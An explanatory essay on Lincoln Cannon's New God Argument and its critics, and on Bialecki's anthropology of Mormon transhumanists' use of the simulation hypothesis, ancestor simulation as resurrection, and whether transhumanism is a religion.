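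Wójtowicz argued that if superhumanity is God, Cannon assumes God's existence at the start and has nothing left to prove. The distinction between generations also answers this objection, because assuming that people will become gods does not assume that a god already exists. Wójtowicz also noticed that the word "God" appears in the titles but not in the premises or conclusions. Inserting it produces statements he evidently thought Cannon would find hard to defend, such as that humanity will survive until it evolves into God. Cannon defended his use of the word as true to the ancient doctrine of theosis, which he also finds in Catholicism. Many Latter-day Saints would be comfortable with this use, but Catholics do not teach that God the Father was once a man, the part of Smith's doctrine that most resembles Cannon's creator.

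The two also disagreed about whether the argument is "empirical", as Cannon calls it. Wójtowicz complained that Cannon had never explained the word. Cannon answered that experience could confirm or refute the argument's claims, even if the observers are future or non-human. Cannon summarized the paper as affirming the argument's logical structure and showing that philosophers are taking it more seriously. But Wójtowicz accepted the logic only with the added rule about "probably", and concluded that it was hard to name the argument's merits, apart perhaps from its originality.

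### Would creators care about us?

Wójtowicz's question about who would receive the compassion is the most damaging one for the God Conclusion. Cannon's account of shared power explains why superhuman beings might cooperate with one another, but our creators might share power widely among themselves and still hold all the power over us. They would not need our help or permission, and we could not retaliate against them. By Cannon's own reasoning, an intelligence that can get what it needs without others is unpredictable and hard to trust.

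The charity arguments of 2008 came closer to addressing this. In the argument from angels, our position was like that of an anthill in a back yard, whose owner could destroy it at any time. But a homeowner who leaves an anthill alone may not care about ants. The argument from creation included two motives for kindness. Bostrom had proposed that simulators might expect reward or punishment from simulators of their own, and the 2008 presentation added that creators might love their creations as parents love their children. The first motive would help us only if our creators suspected that their own makers disapproved of cruelty. Love would be a better motive, but people also breed animals to eat them, so making a creature does not guarantee parental feelings toward it.

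The suffering in our world is evidence about whether its makers are kinder than people. Most people would cure childhood cancer if they could, so kinder makers must have a reason for allowing it. Cannon finds a reason in Latter-day Saint scripture. In his retelling, God's children presented two plans at a council in heaven before this world was created. One plan aimed at thriving but risked terrible misery, while the other aimed to limit suffering but offered no real gains. In this account, God chose the plan for thriving because nobody can create genuine creators without risking evil. Cannon has also written that God gave up power over our world so that people could exercise agency and learn to become like God.

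This works better for the harm people do to each other than for an infant who dies of disease before making any choices. It also relies on scripture that Cannon's atheist audience does not accept. That audience can reasonably treat the amount of suffering as evidence that any makers we have are not especially compassionate toward us.

### Acting on a hope and believing what follows

Cannon defends his assumptions partly on practical grounds. In 2008 he gave the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in five years. Most people would start building something to stop it without waiting for proof that they could succeed. He also observed that someone hoping to win another person's love has a better chance if they are optimistic enough to phone. Such trust can help bring about a future, but it can't help bring about a creator who already existed in the past. Cannon would therefore have to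 argue that people who adopt the assumptions for practical reasons must accept whatever follows from them.

A valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, but premises that are only useful don't make the conclusion any more likely. A rescue team at a collapsed building, for example, has good reason to act as if somebody is alive under the rubble. If somebody is alive, there must be air down there, but the team's reasons for digging are not evidence that there is air. A rescuer who thinks survival is unlikely can dig just as hard without being inconsistent.

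Cannon's criticism therefore applies only to some transhumanists. Those who believe that humanity will survive, share power and create many worlds are inconsistent if they accept the rest of the argument but deny that we probably have a creator. The criticism does not apply to those who work for the same future without believing it will happen, because they think it is worth attempting at almost any odds. Cannon's wording covers both attitudes. In 2022 he wrote of reasons to "behave as if" his first assumption is true, while in version 4.0 he writes of reasons to trust that it is true. His own faith does not depend on the argument. He told the Sunstone audience that Smith had convinced him of the practical value of faith in such a God, and that he had been ready to assert it "even if God didn't exist yet".

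### What believers gain from the reasoning

One benefit Bialecki describes is that members of the MTA can use their ideas to give a rationalist account of their faith to unbelieving colleagues in the technology industry. A programmer can discuss God with them in terms of computing power and superhuman intelligence without asking them to accept anything supernatural. This doesn't always persuade them. In the Scholars & Saints interview, Bialecki said that Mormon transhumanists are often the main targets of secular transhumanists' hostility to religion.

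The ideas also help Latter-day Saints who have come to doubt the supernatural. Bialecki observes that they often began by taking the religion's truth claims very seriously. If God works through natural law, they can understand the promised resurrection and exaltation as things people might achieve through technology, perhaps with help from a superhuman intelligence. They can then present themselves as Church members in good standing, though perhaps slightly odd ones. This matters because leaving the Church can disrupt family ties, marriage and even economic life, which are all closely bound up with religious belief. Wayfare's reviewer similarly describes some MTA members as open atheists who want to stay connected to their family, community and culture.

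Bialecki's observation helps explain how Cannon's argument can be valuable to people even if its premises are doubtful. Someone who wants to remain in the Church may be content with a respectable reason to keep hoping for a compassionate creator, even without proof of one. The 2008 presenters similarly told their Mormon audience that the argument could give their faith a rational basis and improve their dealings with the secular world, and might even persuade some people to become religious. But Bialecki is describing the association's ideas in general, so we can't tell from his account how much of the benefit comes from this argument.

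The argument is less useful to members whose troubles with the Church concern its history and its policies on race, gender and sexuality. For them, according to the review *Mormon Transhumanists*, the movement is "about morals, not knowledge". The argument has also drawn criticism from the Latter-day Saint theologian Blake Ostler, who called Cannon insane for believing the simulation hypothesis. About ten years later, Ostler said on a podcast that people like Cannon "have serious problems in assessing reality". In *Still Insane for Believing the Simulation Hypothesis*, Cannon (2019) accepted the charge, on the grounds that reality is in many ways a mystery.

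## The simulation idea as a picture of the cosmos

Members of the MTA can also use the simulation hypothesis to imagine how God made the world, or how they might one day make worlds themselves. They can do this without trying to persuade anybody or deciding whether any of it is true. Bialecki calls this kind of religious thinking speculation, and he thinks anthropologists have given it too little attention.

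### Speculation beside belief and discipline

In the Scholars & Saints interview, Bialecki said that anthropologists have mostly followed one of two accounts of religion. Clifford Geertz, a twentieth-century American anthropologist, described religion as beliefs and the feelings that make them seem uniquely real. Talal Asad objected that this was a very Protestant idea. After reading about medieval Catholicism, he emphasised discipline, meaning practices that train the body and shape a person. Bialecki thinks belief and discipline depend on each other, because people rarely submit to a discipline unless they believe it will change them, and rarely believe this unless their upbringing has prepared them to.

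In his 2016 talk, Bialecki added that belief and discipline together also close off possibilities for people, and that speculation reopens some of them. People who speculate start from what their religion taught them, but they ask what might be so instead of what they must believe or do. One member told him, "speculation is my religion". Bialecki suggested that speculation is most useful when a religion's beliefs and practices no longer suit the society around it.

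Latter-day Saints have a particular need for speculation. Smith left them a cosmology with many gods and many inhabited worlds, but he did not fully explain how it worked. Revelation could settle such questions, but it would lose its force if leaders used it for every detail, so nineteenth-century writers filled the gaps by speculating. This was risky in a church that depended on unity. In Bialecki's example, interest in spiritualism (the practice of contacting the dead through mediums) led to a challenge to Brigham Young's authority around the 1870s. Fairchild, the Wayfare reviewer, reads Church history as a long effort to separate speculation from revelation. He thinks members may now speculate freely as long as they don't interfere with Church policy, and that Church leaders have left much of the speculation to groups on the margins, such as the MTA.

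Speculation and belief overlap. Many Mormon transhumanists intend to have their bodies frozen when they die, and several have bought "family plans" for it. Someone who spends money on this is doing more than exploring a possibility. But the concept explains how members who disagree about God can enjoy discussing together how a god might make a universe.

### What the simulation hypothesis adds

Bialecki writes that the hypothesis offers members a "non-supernatural technological creationism" that they can grasp intuitively. A believer who can't accept that God spoke the world into being can picture someone running a program instead. In a 2019 post for the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, Bialecki describes this as a "technical vocabulary" for God's creation of the universe. The same vocabulary applies to the future. If creating a world means running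 a simulation, people who became gods would know how to create worlds of their own.

In this picture, God is a simulator, creation means running a simulation, and a miracle is a change to the program. Bostrom's layers of simulations correspond to the series of gods that Snow's couplet suggests. In the 2016 talk, Bialecki called the simulation hypothesis "agnostic" but said that the New God Argument "rhymes" with the Mormon idea of eternal progress. He described the resulting picture of time as layered, with endless worlds before and after ours.

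The picture offers a way around the dispute over whether God wrote the laws of nature or obeys them, since a simulator writes the laws of the simulated world while obeying those of the world outside. But as with any God who writes the laws, people could not count on learning His methods from physics. *Are you praying to a videogame God?* (2023), a journal article on simulation and theology, concludes that the simulation hypothesis makes science almost irrelevant to ultimate questions and gives ethics and value a fundamental place.

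Not every member uses the picture. Bialecki has heard some members draw on physicists' speculation about artificial "pocket universes" to suggest that God made our universe materially. Many are indifferent, either because they don't think anyone created the universe or because they care more about the ethical use of technologies that are nearly here. Others treat Mormonism as an ethical map for becoming gods, even if no God exists yet. Bialecki writes in the same post that the importance of the hypothesis "would be hard to overemphasize". That is hard to reconcile with so many indifferent members, and he gives no figures showing how common each view is.

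### Where the parallel fails

A simulation has to run on a computer. If that computer is itself simulated, both depend on another computer further down. Bostrom's paper refers to a "fundamental level" of reality, whose inhabitants have no simulators to fear. A series of gods needs no such level. Eric Steinhart (2010), in *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, recalls a medieval distinction that helps explain why. Abraham fathered Isaac and Isaac fathered Jacob, but Jacob could go on living after Abraham died. A man moving a stone with a stick, however, has to keep pushing. Thomas Aquinas allowed that a chain of fathers and sons might go back forever, but denied that a chain of pushes could. Gods who produce gods are like the fathers and sons. Nested simulations also need continuous support, as the moving stone does, because switching off one computer ends every world that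 runs on it.

The philosopher Steinhart argues that the levels go down forever. He thinks any particular number of levels would be arbitrary, and that any reason to think our universe is simulated applies equally to the universe that simulates it. This doesn't follow from Bostrom's argument, which counts people in original histories as well as people in simulations. On a street of a thousand houses, 999 have a neighbour on the left, so a resident who has forgotten their house number should expect to have one, even though the first house does not.

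Steinhart then asks why an endless series of computers would exist at all. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Leibniz, who imagined a geometry book that people had been copying forever. Each copy explains the next, but none explains why such books exist. In the same way, Steinhart says, the best explanation for an endless series of finite computers is an infinitely powerful computer outside the series, which he identifies with God. This God runs everything else but does not run on anything. Steinhart associates being physical with being simulated, so his God is not physical. He finds the result closer to Neoplatonism, an ancient philosophy in which all reality comes from a single source through a series of levels, than to Christian theism. It is even further from the teaching of Smith, who rejected the idea of an immaterial God. Smith's God has a body and was once a man, which makes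 Him one member of the series.

The two pictures also differ about where people come from. A simulated person begins to exist when the program runs. Smith taught that each person has a core with no beginning, which Latter-day Saints call an intelligence. They believe God gave these intelligences spirit bodies before sending them to Earth, where they have no memory of that earlier life and their characters are tested. To keep this doctrine, a member might suppose that minds enter the simulation from outside, like players joining a game. But this would undermine Bostrom's reasoning, in which simulated people vastly outnumber the original ones because computers can produce new minds with few resources. If every simulated person needs a mind from outside, the supply of such minds limits the number of simulated people.

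Latter-day Saints also value bodies more than many transhumanists do. They regard receiving a body as one of the purposes of life on Earth, and Fairchild thinks this could restrain some of transhumanism's wilder projects. In his Wayfare review, he worried that people who seek a disembodied existence would neglect caring for those who suffer now. An MTA member named Carl replied in the comments that simulation and embodiment are "not mutually exclusive". He wrote that we may already be living in a simulation and our bodies still matter to us, and that a simulated life less relational or meaningful than this one would be a curse. Fairchild answered that he had been thinking of techno-optimists more generally, and of certain transhumanists who do want to leave their bodies behind.

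Carl's reply works for human bodies, because a simulated hand can hold another simulated hand. It works less well for God's body. If God lives near Kolob, He is somewhere in our own universe, and people have proposed locations for Kolob, including the centre of the galaxy. A simulator might well have a body, but we couldn't reach it by travelling through our space.

### Duties to simulated people

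Bialecki found that the picture affects how members think about artificial minds. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the best-known secular transhumanists, has predicted that people will be able to have sex with virtual celebrities. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor who helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association, objected to artificial sexual partners mainly because users might become addicted and neglect God and other people. He suggested only at the end that humans might someday have a moral duty to such partners.

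At the MTA's 2015 conference, a board member cited Benek's criticism, and others returned to the example throughout the day. According to Bialecki's post for CASTAC, they shifted the concern from the user to the virtual celebrity, whose agency the user would violate. When Bialecki later raised the case in interviews, members disagreed about deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body, including whether it was wrong to make one purely for private use. But everything he heard about conscious simulations "read like settled law". Members held that such a being would have rights and that nobody could treat it as a mere instrument.

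An engineer at Ancestry.com, a genealogy company in Utah, raised a similar problem. He told Bialecki that his coworkers had talked about using the company's family records and genetic data to create ancestor simulations. Almost at once, he began to worry about what would happen if conscious or nearly conscious beings were a company's intellectual property.

Bialecki attributes this concern to the members' cosmology. In that cosmology, gods create and care for intelligences, and if we may be simulations ourselves, we have no real basis for treating other simulated people as a different kind of being. The cosmology can't be the only reason, since anyone who thinks a program can suffer has a reason not to mistreat it. But it may explain why MTA members began with the virtual person's interests, which Benek left until last.

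The Mormon Transhumanist Association likewise holds that computed worlds would be as real to their inhabitants as ours is to us, and that creating them with compassion would be among the highest expressions of godhood. This strengthens the doubt that kind creators would copy a history like ours, because the simulated victims of its famines and massacres would have rights.

### Simulated ancestors and the resurrection

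Many members go further and regard a simulated ancestor as a resurrected one. Bialecki traces this to baptism for the dead. Latter-day Saints believe that only people with bodies can undergo the rituals that lead to the highest heaven, so a living person is baptized on behalf of someone who has died, and the dead person can accept or refuse the baptism. Smith announced the practice in 1840. He soon required a recorder to witness each baptism and write down the details, and taught that what the recorder wrote on Earth would also stand in heaven. Bialecki concludes that the record does more than describe the baptism, because the baptism has no effect without it.

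The Church has since built an enormous archive to support these rituals. Its free website, FamilySearch, has information on about eight billion names, and the Church keeps the original microfilms in a vault inside a granite mountain near Salt Lake City. A Church publication from 1979 described the vault as "where a billion people 'live'". Ancestry.com, which two BYU graduates founded, also collects DNA, and has partly reconstructed the genomes of nineteenth-century people from the DNA of their descendants. Some of Ancestry.com's programmers and some Mormon transhumanists, two groups that overlap considerably, imagine using such data to simulate the dead. Living people might then talk with their ancestors in virtual reality, or bring them into our world with some future form of 3D printing. In *How to Raise the Dead*, Cannon (2019) told the MTA's annual conference that people had probably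 already started the work of resurrection.

The simulation hypothesis can persuade members that simulated ancestors would be real people, since members who think they live in a simulation already consider themselves real. It doesn't show that the simulated ancestors would be the same people who died. A program might produce a conscious woman with the face and memories of somebody's great-grandmother, and she might still be a new person. Bialecki noticed that members tended not to raise this objection, which he attributes to the wider Mormon habit of letting the archive determine what is true, so that a good enough record of a person comes to count as the person.

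Mormon transhumanists could instead have taken their confidence about copies from transhumanism, not from baptism for the dead. According to Farman, the anthropologist whose account Bialecki is testing, secular transhumanists expect to survive being copied onto a computer because they believe that people consist of information. What members say about cryonics gives Bialecki better evidence of a Mormon influence. Some transhumanists now think of a frozen body as a store of information for building a new one. When Bialecki asked Mormon transhumanists what would then happen to the old body, more than one said that the new body would probably include material from it. They saw no technical need for this, but thought it would give the person a feeling of continuity. Bialecki knows of no secular transhumanist who has proposed it, and a belief that people are only information gives no reason to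 expect it.

### Is secular transhumanism a religion in disguise?

Secular transhumanists also discuss ancestor simulations, but Bialecki finds that they do so mostly to explain why simulators would have made a world like ours. They are just as likely to suggest that the simulators wanted entertainment or a test of how history might have gone differently. Few show much interest in simulating the dead themselves. Kurzweil is a famous exception, since he has collected his late father's writings, music and DNA in the hope of recreating him as an artificial intelligence. But he wants to bring back only his father, and has expressed ambivalence even about his mother, whereas Mormon transhumanists hope to resurrect everyone. In the Scholars & Saints interview, Bialecki also contrasted Mormon transhumanists, who think that people must do this work together, with transhumanists who expect a superintelligence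 at the end of time to revive whole worlds and so only have to wait.

Steinhart's version of the afterlife also differs in whom it includes. He suggests that our simulators might keep a record of each life and use it to re-create the person after death, perhaps one level closer to God each time. But he expects simulators to preserve mainly the records of people who lead interesting lives. Latter-day Saint genealogists, by contrast, search parish registers and ships' passenger lists for people about whom almost nothing else is known.

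Bialecki uses these contrasts to argue against scholars who call secular transhumanism a religion that fails to recognise itself. They point out that transhumanists promise immortality, as Christianity does, and that transhumanist predictions about runaway artificial intelligence resemble stories of the apocalypse. Bialecki sees a cruel irony in telling people who often reject religion fiercely that they are religious. He also argues that if Farman is right to call secular transhumanism thoroughly secular, adding a real religion to it should produce noticeable changes. He finds such changes in the duty to raise all the dead, the authority of records and the attachment to physical remains.

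The contrasts show that the resemblance between transhumanism and Christianity is shallower than it looks. They don't prove that secular transhumanism is not a religion, because two religions can differ greatly. Bialecki partly concedes this when he writes that secular transhumanism "may not not be a religion" but "is also not a religion", and he says that simply classifying it would be somewhat uninteresting. His evidence also comes from a single religious group, and Buddhist or Muslim transhumanists might differ from secular ones in other ways, or hardly at all.

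Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, build on Bialecki's work but reach a different conclusion. They follow the philosopher and psychologist William James, who defined religion by what individuals feel and do in relation to whatever they consider divine. James thought mystical experiences were hard to put into words, seemed to give knowledge, were brief, and felt as if a greater power had taken hold. Horváth and Lovász argue that transhumanism can function as a religion when it leads to such experiences. They call the result "technognostic", meaning it combines confidence in technology with a religious hope for transcendence.

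This approach lets Horváth and Lovász criticise both sides of the earlier debate. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of ideas, considers transhumanism a secular faith and a new religious movement, while Boris Rähme considers it an ideology because most of it does not involve the supernatural. Horváth and Lovász object that neither pays enough attention to what transhumanists experience. Their main example comes from Bialecki's book, in which a Mormon transhumanist recalls an emergency during childbirth and describes her gratitude to the machines that saved her and her son, and her fondness for their humming. Horváth and Lovász find "all the hallmarks" of religious experience in such accounts.

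Her account suggests dependence on a greater power, but she had no apparent difficulty putting it into words, and many patients feel grateful to the equipment that kept them alive. She also already belongs to a religious movement, so her experience can't show that secular transhumanists have religious experiences. Horváth and Lovász call for more research on that question. For now, their conclusion is compatible with Bialecki's, because he denies only that secular transhumanism is just another variety of religion, and they claim only that transhumanism can work as a religion for people who experience it that way.
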